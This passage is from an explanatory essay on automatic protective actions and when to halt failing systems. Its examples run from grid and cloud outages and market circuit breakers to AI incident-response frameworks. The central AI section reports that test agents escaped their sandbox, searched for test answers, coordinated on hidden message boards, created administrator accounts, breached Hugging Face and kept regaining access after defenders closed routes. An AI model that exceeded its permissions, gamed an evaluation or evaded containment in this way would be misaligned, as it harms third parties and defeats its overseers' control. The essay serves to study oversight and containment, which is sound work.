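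Albustami and Taha argue that operators could have detected the danger in advance. For each possible event, their method calculates how much of every plant's remaining margin would be used up before voltage controls can respond. In simulations, including one of a large grid that reproduces the Spanish mechanism, the method flagged every event that set off a second disconnection within the time studied. But it requires data on each plant's settings and where the plant measures voltage, and much of this information was missing in Spain. Without these data, the method can only report that safety isn't guaranteed.

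### When healthy computers fail the test

A similar cascade began at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to a large share of the internet, late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time. It started with a fault in the automatic system that maintains the internet addresses of one of AWS's databases. Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 am on 20 October, but the outage lasted nearly 12 more hours, partly because of automatic protection.

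A load balancer spreads incoming connections over many servers. AWS regularly tests the servers behind it and stops sending traffic to any that fail. That morning, new servers came into use before the network had received the settings it needed to reach them. They failed the test although nothing was wrong with them, passed the next one, and failed again. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, this switching overloaded the testing system and delayed the tests. The delays triggered an automatic failover, which took capacity in whole zones out of service. Customers whose remaining servers couldn't handle the traffic had connection errors.

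AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am. At 9:36, engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought the working servers back into use and stopped the errors. The load balancers were safer without this protection until the underlying trouble ended, and engineers switched it back on at 2:09 pm.

The same assumption failed in a different way at Lambda, another AWS service, which runs customers' programs on demand. The failed tests caused automatic systems to shut down some of Lambda's internal servers. Normally this does little harm, since a replacement starts within minutes. That morning AWS was struggling to start new servers, so the shutdowns left Lambda short of capacity. Whoever wrote the rule had reasonably assumed that a server is easy to replace, but that stopped being true during the same incident that made the servers look faulty.

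AWS now plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed tests. This comes from the company's account of its own failure, which does not estimate how many working servers the load balancers removed.

### Facebook removes itself from the internet

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 began during routine maintenance, when an engineer ran a command meant to check the capacity of the network connecting the company's data centres and accidentally disconnected all of them. A bug in the tool that should have blocked the command let it through. Santosh Janardhan, then the company's head of infrastructure, described what happened next in a post the following day.

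Facebook had *name servers* at smaller sites around the world. These computers translate a name such as facebook.com into a machine's numerical address. Each one announced a route to itself so that the rest of the internet could find it. A name server that could no longer reach the data centres withdrew its announcement, because it had probably lost its own connection and another name server could do the work better.

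This rule was sensible when a single site broke. On 4 October, every name server lost contact with the data centres at the same moment, so they all withdrew. They were still running, but nobody could reach them.

The withdrawals made the outage worse, though Facebook would have been down anyway because its data centres were cut off. Many of the company's internal tools depended on the same name servers, so engineers lost the tools they would normally have used to investigate, and some had to travel to the data centres and get through physical security. The failure also increased the load on other companies' systems. Apps and people kept requesting addresses that no server could supply, and Cloudflare reported that its public name service received 30 times its usual number of such requests.

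The outage lasted about six hours. Janardhan wrote that the company also had to bring services back gradually, because a sudden return of traffic could have caused new crashes.

A name server's own connection doesn't show whether the server or the data centre is at fault. If every other name server reports losing its connection too, a shared cause is far more likely than dozens of separate ones. If each of 50 sites independently lost its connection for one minute in a thousand, the chance of at least five being cut off in any given minute would be about two in a billion. A rule that checked how many other servers had already withdrawn could therefore have distinguished a local fault from a general one almost perfectly, although a network failure might make that check impossible.

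### Robotaxis in the dark

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went out across much of the city, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

The company explained a few days later that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a member of staff to confirm its assessment of the situation, and waits for the answer. The power cut caused many cars to send requests at the same time, so the requests piled up and some cars waited too long on streets that were already congested.

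Stopping to request help is a good safe state for one car on an ordinary evening, but it depends on a shared resource, the staff who answer. Suppose staff can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receive 200, so cars hardly wait. If a power cut raises the number to 1,200 an hour, the queue grows by 600 an hour, and a car that requests help one hour into the power cut waits an hour for an answer. Stopped cars also block other cars, which may then need help too.

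Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. It said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so they could act more decisively. The figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't show how serious the problem was, because the company did not say how many cars got stuck or for how long.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

The machines in these cases reacted only after something passed a limit. In a market, people know the limit and can act before the price reaches it.

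A *circuit breaker* halts trading to interrupt a chain of selling, as the five-second pause in Chicago did in 2010. China introduced one for its whole stock market at the start of 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, rose or fell by 5 per cent, trading stopped for 15 minutes. A move of 7 per cent ended trading for the day.

On 4 January, the first day of trading under the new rule, the index fell by 5 per cent soon after lunch, which halted trading for 15 minutes. About six minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent and the market closed for the day. On 7 January, the first halt came within 13 minutes of the opening. After the restart, the fall reached 7 per cent in about two minutes, and the market closed for the day after roughly a quarter of an hour of actual trading. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after it had been in force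 for four trading days.

The regulator's spokesman said the circuit breaker had produced a "magnet effect", in which a price moves faster towards a limit because traders expect a halt, though it had not been the main cause of the fall. Someone who wants to sell this week has a reason to sell now if they think the market may close in ten minutes. The Chinese thresholds made this reason especially strong because, after the first halt, the index had to fall only two more percentage points before trading stopped for the day.

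The speed of the second fall on both days fits this explanation, but a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders were also pushing prices down. The slump continued after the circuit breaker was removed, and the index fell by about 6 per cent on 26 January.

### Do limits attract prices elsewhere?

*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), by the finance professor Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, models how traders who fear a halt bring their trades forward, which makes prices more volatile and can make the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, reaches a similar result for investors who have borrowed to buy shares. They can't reduce their debts while the market is closed, so they sell as a closure becomes likely.

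Researchers have trouble measuring the effect because a price close to a limit has usually been moving fast already. They have to show that it moved faster than it would have without the limit, and the results differ between markets.

On the Taiwan exchange, where shares could then move by at most 7 per cent a day, David Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit. They found only weak evidence of this at the lower limit, where a theory about panic selling would predict it. Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz (2004) found behaviour consistent with the magnet effect in New York, but their evidence came from a single day, 27 October 1997, when circuit breakers halted the market and then closed it early.

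Other studies found no such effect, or the opposite one. Henk Berkman and Onno Steenbeek (1998) examined futures on Japan's Nikkei index, which traded in both Osaka and Singapore, and found no sign that prices sped up as they approached the limit. Traders who can go to another exchange have less reason to hurry. Marcelle Arak and Richard Cook (1997) found that prices of American government bond futures tended to move slightly away from the limit when they were near it.

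The most relevant recent test came in March 2020, when American shares fell by 7 per cent on four days and the market halted for 15 minutes each time. Prices didn't reach the next threshold, 13 per cent, on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and other financial firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But its members had helped to design the system, and the central bank was supporting markets in the same weeks. Still, the contrast with China suggests that the distance between thresholds matters. The American gap of six percentage points leaves far more room than China's gap of two for buyers to return before anyone has to fear being locked in.

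### Similar models in a financial crisis

Investors can react alike without any published threshold if they use similar models. In August 2007, several American funds that chose shares by computer lost large sums within three days, while the overall market hardly moved. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* that at least one large fund had probably sold its holdings quickly. This lowered the value of similar holdings elsewhere, and other funds then sold to limit their losses. Khandani and Lo inferred this by simulating a typical strategy, since they had no access to the funds' records.

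The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann expect AI to make such episodes faster and more uniform. In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024), they argue that few companies can afford the data, computing and staff that the best models need, so banks will tend to buy similar systems trained on similar data. In a crisis, each bank must decide whether to stay in a market or get out, and it cares more about surviving than about this year's profit. If getting out is the right choice, a bank does better by leaving early. AI systems would reach the decision quickly and at about the same time, so a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

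If banks rely on the same AI model, many of them can become more likely to sell at once, even if no single bank becomes more likely to sell. Suppose each of ten banks has a 10 per cent chance of selling after a shock. If they decide independently, the chance that five or more sell is about one in 600. If all ten rely on the same model, they all sell or none do, and the chance that all ten sell is one in ten. The average number of sellers is one in both cases.

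Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge that small crises could also become rarer, because banks may keep lending and buying through shocks that would have frightened people when their models indicate that staying is safe. In a 2025 report on AI in the financial system, the Bank of England also warned about shared weaknesses, noting that widespread use of a few models could lead firms to take the same positions and respond to stress in the same way.

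Direct evidence is scarce, and some of it points the other way. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee's *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025) tested language models on a classic laboratory task in which traders receive private information and can see what others have done. The models relied on their own information more than people did and followed the crowd less. But when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit, the models could be induced to follow the crowd where that was the best strategy. The experiment tested whether models copy each other, so it provides weaker evidence about Danielsson and Uthemann's main worry that models may make the same choice without copying, because they see the same data and have the same aim.

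### Promises made in advance

If a crisis can unfold in minutes, a central bank that needs a weekend to agree on a rescue will act too late. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore suggest that authorities prepare some responses in advance, such as emergency lending that starts automatically under defined conditions. They also want authorities to run their own AI systems and connect them to the banks' systems, to test how the banks' models would respond to a proposed measure before it is used.

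A trigger for closing the market gives traders a reason to leave before it closes, while a trigger for lending gives them less reason to leave at all if they trust that cash will be available. Deposit insurance discourages bank runs in the same way. In 2012 the European Central Bank announced that it was ready to buy the bonds of troubled euro countries under certain conditions. The borrowing costs of Spain and Italy fell, and the bank never bought any bonds under that programme.

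The bank kept the right to refuse, however, so investors had to guess what it would do. An automatic promise would be more credible but easier to exploit. A bank that knows exactly how large a fall will trigger the use of public money has less reason to avoid risk beforehand, and a trading model rewarded only for profit could learn to take more risk too, without anyone at the bank planning it. Danielsson and Uthemann's proposal also depends on authorities choosing the right conditions in advance, as the engineers of the Spanish load-shedding scheme had to do.

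## Should an AI system that causes an incident be stopped before it is understood?

Grid engineers and stock exchanges can decide in advance what should trigger action because they know roughly what a power shortage or a market crash looks like. A company whose AI system starts behaving oddly may not know whether the cause is a broken test, a clever shortcut or an attack on someone else. Staff can watch the system more closely, remove some of its permissions, isolate it or halt it.

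| Response | What it protects | What it interrupts | Evidence it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| More monitoring | Nothing directly, but staff can step in sooner | Almost nothing | None, unless the system alters its own records |
| Fewer permissions | Whatever the system could reach with those permissions | Tasks that need them | A clear trail, if the system switches to another route |
| Isolation | Everything outside the isolated environment | Work that needs a connection | Signs of where the system was heading, and files it stored elsewhere |
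| Full halt | Everything, if staff find every running copy | All its work, and any service that depends on it | The contents of memory and of temporary machines |

Stopping an AI model usually destroys less evidence than stopping an infected computer. The model is a file that survives being switched off, and developers normally record what it wrote and did. They can also run it again on the same task, though it may behave differently the second time.

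A halt can also be narrow. OpenAI's monitoring follows a whole working session and can pause that session alone, according to IT Brief New Zealand. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had misbehaved during limited internal use. Staff paused access to it, built new tests from what they had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring.

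### A framework for loss of control

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, published in May 2026, Gruetzemacher proposes a framework for matching the response to the severity of the incident. It covers cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. No response plan can help when regaining control is impossible, so he recommends changing infrastructure beforehand to prevent those cases. He divides the rest into accidental and adversarial incidents.

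In an accidental incident, the harm comes from how systems interact, as when trading programs react to each other faster than people can intervene. For these incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers like those in stock markets, designed to reset quickly. In an adversarial incident, an AI system is working against human control. For these, he recommends escalatory measures, which are increasingly severe steps that need approval at increasingly senior levels. People keep each step in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

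Both kinds of incident have three classes:

- **Class 0** calls for local measures, up to disrupting a single data centre.
- **Class 1** justifies significant restrictions on infrastructure, such as shutting down networks or whole regions of cloud computing.
- **Class 2** justifies emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure such as power, which could harm billions of people.

Gruetzemacher suggests moving to a stronger class of measures when the damage to society exceeds roughly what those measures would cause. Suppose a regional network shutdown would cost £1 billion and a rogue system is doing £100 million of damage a day. Officials following this rule would shut the network down after ten days, at a total cost of £2 billion. If the attack ended by itself before then, they would have avoided a needless shutdown. When damage builds up steadily, the rule never costs more than twice the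 best choice in hindsight. That limit doesn't hold if most of the harm comes all at once.

The classes are also hard to assign early because Gruetzemacher defines them by the response an incident calls for, so a responder can't identify the class first and then look up what to do. He leaves detection and verification out of the framework. He also acknowledges that the boundaries between classes are unclear and that he doesn't explain how to tell an accidental incident from an adversarial one. Class 2 measures require extremely high confidence, which he concedes people may not reach quickly.

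This matters less for Class 0, because stopping one run is a sensible first step in either kind of incident. A responder could start there and escalate if early signs appear, such as the system reaching somebody else's computers or coming back after staff close one route. A real incident two months later showed how such signs can look at the time.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to see the models' full ability. The agents were not supposed to have open access to the internet, but some gained it and searched for the answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to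 release.

This timeline combines the technical report that OpenAI published in August with accounts from Hugging Face. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
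| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | An agent obtains internal data from a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The last attacker action that Hugging Face could recover |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
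| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert shows unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI stops ExploitGym and learns that its agents were probably the attackers |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates the detection only to "earlier this week", after an attack that had run over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the first response was slower than it wanted. Its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked stolen credentials without knowing whose agents they were dealing with.

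The two companies connected their incidents almost by chance. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to its own break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI's halt on 20 July came a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, so it could not have protected Hugging Face. It did stop agents that had since gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and shut off 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also blocked ExploitGym from running.

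Stopping the models themselves took longer. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 25 July they stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives, and on 29 July they shut down another version they had since identified. A full halt took nine days, apparently because nobody had a complete list of what was running where. OpenAI is now building tools to find and stop evaluations across the company.

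### What the responders needed to know

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had traced the suspicious activity to a particular evaluation and knew that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move around the network. They could not have known that agents would break into another company two weeks later, but they needed no further diagnosis to stop that run. If the stop had proved needless, it would mainly have delayed some test results.

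Stopping it might not have prevented the breach, though. OpenAI suspended this work on 5 July, and its agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart. The responders had diagnosed a compromised service, so they rebuilt it and blocked the routes they had found. The leaders of the incident response didn't yet see the significance of the messages between agents. The models then went back to the same test, with the same reasons to look for a way out.

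OpenAI found those reasons only after a long investigation, and no one could have found them in an afternoon in June. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The research model was also unusually persistent, and earlier training had sometimes rewarded it for getting round obstacles in ways nobody intended. The breach therefore suggests that a company needs to know much less to stop a system than to restart it safely.

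Gruetzemacher similarly warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat puts people back where they started. Removing the original model would not have been enough here, because on 19 July agents running a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

The breach resembles one of his own Class 0 examples, an agent in a data centre that spreads malicious software until its developer detects and terminates it. Whether the breach was accidental or adversarial is less clear. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but it rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. Investigators learned about the motive afterwards, but defenders could see during the attack that the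 agent kept regaining access, and a circuit breaker that resets quickly is unsafe against an agent that does this.

Much of this account depends on OpenAI's description of its own mistakes. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore doesn't cover the decision in June or the clean-up.

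### Thirty minutes to prove a false alarm

OpenAI has since reversed the burden of proof. If its monitoring software detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the software pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, staff would presumably have stopped the run after the alert on 27 June, since they had confirmed that the activity was real.

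The monitoring covers training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models in the breach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI extended it to every use of its next model, Astra, with tools after 7 August. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it checks.

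OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company made this estimate after it knew what to look for. Staff would also need an early warning, because the software may take 30 minutes to raise an alert and they then have another 30 to decide. On 11 July, working Hugging Face credentials appeared on the agents' message board only 26 minutes after an agent obtained the first internal data from Hugging Face.

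### Stopping a model and pausing its training

Stopping a running system ends what it is doing now. A pause in training delays the next, more capable version and gives developers time to correct what a model has learned. Postponing a release protects future customers, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, because the main model was meant only for internal use.

Training a model with reinforcement learning also involves running it, because the model learns by attempting tasks, often with tools, and receiving rewards for success. Some of the first warning signs at OpenAI, in May, came from training runs.

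OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several halts after the breach. The company first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then decided one workload at a time what could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced these measures on 18 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time that OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

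OpenAI paused training because of both the breach and preliminary signs that Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical, so it was acting partly on what a model might do later. It used the two weeks to strengthen and attack its own research environments and to extend its monitoring. For the largest run, it wanted evidence from smaller runs that the model behaved well.

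Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also paused work that summer, halting external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, reports that the company had reviewed 141,006 evaluation sessions and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached real systems. An outside company's test environment, which everyone had believed to be closed, was connected to the internet.

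Anthropic was trying to prevent further incidents, not to contain one in progress. It later described stronger isolation, checks on test environments before work begins, and software that blocks suspicious actions and alerts people. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Its first review had missed this incident because it had left out some sessions, so the review was an incomplete guide to what needed fixing.

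OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start of the pause at 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's internet access to 2 September, which is probably a misprint.

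During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred internet access during training of its most advanced models. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so more difficult routes may remain.

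On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

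### Is a halt cheap?

People who favour stopping first can point out that the halts at OpenAI and Anthropic mainly interrupted research. OpenAI complains of great cost and delay, but its halts don't appear to have cut off a hospital or a bank. The incident could have done much more harm. Agents had gained administrator-level access to a group of Hugging Face's servers, and the defenders didn't know what the agents were trying to do. According to Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed turned out to be five datasets apparently connected with the tests. The defenders could not have relied on such a fortunate outcome.

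Stopping a model that thousands of organisations use would be more disruptive. If hospitals relied on it to sort urgent cases, switching it off everywhere would create emergencies in places the incident had never touched. Hugging Face faced a small version of this problem when it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

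A halt can also target the wrong system. On 16 July, Hugging Face thought the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted downloadable one. The agents actually came from an internal test at OpenAI. If officials had responded by cutting off downloadable models, Hugging Face would have lost its best tool for the investigation while ExploitGym kept running at OpenAI. Schneier suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Hugging Face could rebuild its servers without knowing who the attacker was, but a government needs to identify the culprit correctly before it retaliates.

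Critics also argue that people learn little from a stopped system. The suspension in early July supports this, since OpenAI learned about flaws in one service but almost nothing about why its agents had attacked it. OpenAI learned far more from the September pause because staff used it to look for further ways out. After the July breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. If that result holds up, restrictions could make many full halts unnecessary, but OpenAI could run the experiment safely only after it had stopped the original agents.

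Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid halts, because a company that pauses alone loses time to its rivals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that laboratories and countries should start building tools to coordinate the pace of development. Without such coordination, a company that expects every serious alert to halt its work for weeks has a motive to make its alarms less sensitive.

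## Which limits make an automatic first action recoverable?

If staff can quickly undo an automatic action, a false alarm does little harm, and nobody has much reason to make the alarm less sensitive. Designers can make these actions easier to undo by limiting what the software may do, how often and for how long, and by deciding in advance who can stop it.

Suppose the hospital allows its software to isolate servers at night without human approval. Each limit the hospital adds guards against one kind of failure, but usually also lets some real attacks get further.

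### Start with what people can undo

The simplest limit is on which actions the software can take. The hospital can let it isolate a server or suspend an account, but not wipe a disk or delete a backup. PocketOS would have lost much less if its agent could have deleted data only by the route that gave customers 48 hours to change their minds.

Reversible actions are often weaker than irreversible ones. Isolating a server stops ransomware from spreading over the network, but the ransomware can keep encrypting that server's files. Software could copy the disk before wiping it, which makes the wipe partly reversible, but the attack continues while the copy is being made.

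An action is reversible only within a stated time and with known consequences. GitHub's failover was easy to reverse until users' changes began to reach the West Coast. The hospital can reconnect a server in minutes, but that won't help a patient who has already missed a dose because the drug-dispensing system relied on that server. So staff need to check what depends on each server before they list its isolation as reversible.

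### Limit the reach and the repetition

The hospital could also let the software isolate no more than five servers an hour. If each needless isolation costs £20,000, a badly written rule could then do about £100,000 of damage in an hour before a person had to look at it. A limit on repetition would have helped the Lion Air pilots, whose plane's software pushed the nose down more than 20 times based on the same bad reading. The hospital's limit must cover all its protective software together, because ten programs with a limit of five each could still isolate 50 servers an hour and overload the rest.

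The drawback of the limit is that a fast attack can infect a sixth server. An attacker who knows the limit could also use it up by setting off false alarms on five unimportant machines. When the software reaches its limit, it should therefore stop and wake somebody up.

Requiring two independent signs of an attack reduces false containments. A burst of renamed files and an attempt to delete the backups are a good pair, because few ordinary jobs do both. But some attackers will produce only one sign, or produce the second too late.

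### Decide when the action ends

The £20,000 estimate for a needless isolation assumed that someone would clear the server within 30 minutes. If the software isolates it at two in the morning and nobody looks until eight, the cost is £8,000 plus six hours at £400 a minute, or £152,000. NHIMG, an industry group concerned with the accounts that software uses, warns that a temporary containment rule can outlast the event it was meant for. It recommends giving such rules a time limit and a way to restore the previous state.

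An automatic expiry raises the question of what should happen when the time runs out. Keeping a harmless server offline costs £400 a minute, while reconnecting an infected one costs £5,000 a minute. If p is now the probability that the server is infected, reconnecting is cheaper when:

(1 − p) × 400 > p × 5,000

This gives a p below about 0.07. The software should therefore reconnect the server automatically only if further checks have made an attack very unlikely. Otherwise, it should keep the server isolated and call the next person on the list. Restoring access by default makes sense where a long interruption is more dangerous than the suspected threat, for example if the software has suspended the account doctors use to prescribe drugs.

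People can also renew emergency measures out of habit. American law ends a national emergency after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than four decades. A renewal requirement is more useful if the person renewing the measure has to give fresh evidence for it.

Somebody also has to end the emergency as a whole and return authority from emergency rules to ordinary decision-making, a step called the *hand-back*. If nobody is named to do this, each department may wait for another to declare the network safe. The hospital could name its head of operations, with a deputy, and set conditions in advance, such as a day without new alarms and a check of every isolated server.

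It may be wise to hand control back to someone other than the person who ordered the isolation because, as Weick warned, people who have acted publicly tend to defend their reason for acting. But a newcomer needs time to learn what happened, so the hand-back should list what is still switched off and what is still unexplained. The Lion Air captain who landed safely in Jakarta never told the engineer that he had used the cutout switches, and the next crew took off without knowing.

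### Keep the evidence and practise the way back

Software that acts first should store a record of each action where neither the software nor an intruder can change it. The hospital needs extra storage for these records, which may contain patients' private data.

Staff also need to practise undoing the action. On 1 August 2012, a rollback made a software fault worse at the American broker Knight Capital. According to the SEC's 2013 order, Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated an old function that kept buying and selling after it had filled them. Knight's staff then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

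Going back to the previous version is usually a sensible first action, but here the previous version contained the fault. A rehearsal on a copy of the system might have revealed this. Rehearsals take time and can themselves cause outages, and staff may do worse in a real emergency than in practice on a quiet afternoon. Even so, rehearsals give the hospital a measured restart time to use in estimating C, the cost of a false containment.

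Finally, an override must work before the mistake does most of its harm. At the hospital, the technician must be able to reach the controls even if the software has isolated the server that runs them. Facebook's engineers learned this when they lost access to their tools. A separate route, such as a physical switch or a second network, solves this problem but also gives intruders another way to turn off the protection.

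### Where an agent may act alone

Three South Korean researchers have combined most of these limits in a single framework. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, borrow the idea of an *operational design domain* from the regulation of automated vehicles. For a vehicle, this is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. For a security agent, Kang and colleagues define it as a set of permitted combinations:

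ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

A stands for the assets the agent may affect, T for the times at which it may act, D for the sensitivity of the data involved, and P for the permitted responses. The whole combination has to be in the set. An agent might have permission to isolate a test computer on an ordinary afternoon but not during a software migration. Kang and colleagues give an example for a company:

| Dimension | The agent may act alone | The agent may not act alone |
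|---|---|---|
| Assets | Test computers and accounts kept apart from live systems | Live account roles and services that customers use |
| Times | Normal supervised operation and approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases and change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data and trade secrets |
| Responses | Observing, raising alerts, slowing traffic and isolating one computer | Revoking credentials or changing policy across whole organisations |

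The agent is always in one of four control states. In the advisory state, it proposes an action and a person decides. In the reversible state, it acts alone, but only in ways that staff can undo within a set time, such as quarantining one computer. In the high-impact state, it may take a serious step that people have authorised beforehand, such as freezing the account that a critical program runs under, and people must review the step afterwards. In the halt state, it stops work and keeps only minimal authority. Staff must have at least two independent ways to halt it.

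Kang and colleagues also suspend the agent's authority to act alone if a rollback rehearsal fails or recovery takes longer than its time budget. The suspension lasts until staff have tested the procedure again.

### Oversight as a probability

Many organisations describe human oversight by saying that a person is "in the loop". Kang and colleagues replace this with a quantity that an organisation can estimate:

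P_int = probability that a qualified person overrides the action within time τ, given the control state and the time of day

The data would come from records of how fast staff acknowledge alerts, tests of the override controls, and on-call rotas. Suppose the hospital runs 40 surprise drills at night, and a technician overrides the software within the ten-minute limit in 24 of them. The estimated chance of a timely override at night is then 0.6, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.45 to 0.74. If 38 of 40 daytime drills succeed, the daytime estimate is 0.95, so the same override button provides much less protection at night.

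A drill or an acknowledgement log measures how quickly someone responds, but not whether that person would recognise a mistake. If the night technician has a 0.6 chance of responding in time and recognises 80 per cent of needless isolations, the chance of a timely correction is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. Kang and colleagues insist that the person should be able to understand the action as well as override it, but understanding is harder to measure than speed.

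They use the probability in a score for how much responsibility falls on the organisation that deployed the agent:

L = α × (1 if the action was outside the domain) + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × (1 if the organisation broke the safe-harbour conditions)

Policymakers or organisations choose the weights α, β and γ. The seven safe-harbour conditions are signs of reasonable care, and include written boundaries, independent testing, logs that reveal tampering, rehearsed overrides, and incident reports after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days. Meeting them gives no legal immunity, and the score doesn't calculate damages.

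The score goes up when a timely override is unlikely. That is reasonable for assigning responsibility, but it would be a poor guide to whether the agent should act, because a hospital with nobody available to correct a needless isolation also has nobody to stop a real attack.

In the hospital example, suppose that if nobody responds within ten minutes, nobody responds for six hours, by which time real ransomware has done its full £650,000 of damage. At night, a needless isolation costs £68,000 on average, and waiting for a person during a real attack costs £290,000. By day, the figures are £19,000 and £80,000. In both cases, acting first is justified if the probability of an attack is above about 0.19. Better staffing reduces the harm from both errors, but a low P_int doesn't by itself determine whether the agent should wait.

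### A migration mistaken for ransomware

Kang and colleagues apply the framework to two invented incidents. In one, a company has approved a bulk migration of files on a critical application server. An agent sees a program renaming huge numbers of files and mistakes this for ransomware. It isolates the server, ends users' sessions and freezes the account the application runs under. This interrupts a service that customers are using.

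The audit first identifies the agent's control state, which the researchers class as reversible. The action then fails the check for being inside the authorised domain, because nobody had entered the migration in the agent's schedule. It passes the other three checks: enough evidence survived, a person could override the action in time, and the rollback worked.

Kang and colleagues hold the company mainly responsible, because it failed to tell the agent about the planned change. They also expect the supplier to test how the agent copes with changing data. They propose limiting the agent to advice whenever information about planned changes is missing, requiring two independent signs of ransomware, and suspending the agent's authority after repeated false alarms on the same kind of asset.

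The first remedy would probably have prevented this outage, but an attacker who blocked the feed of planned changes, or struck during a genuine migration, would face an agent that can only give advice. The company would need to have someone available at those times.

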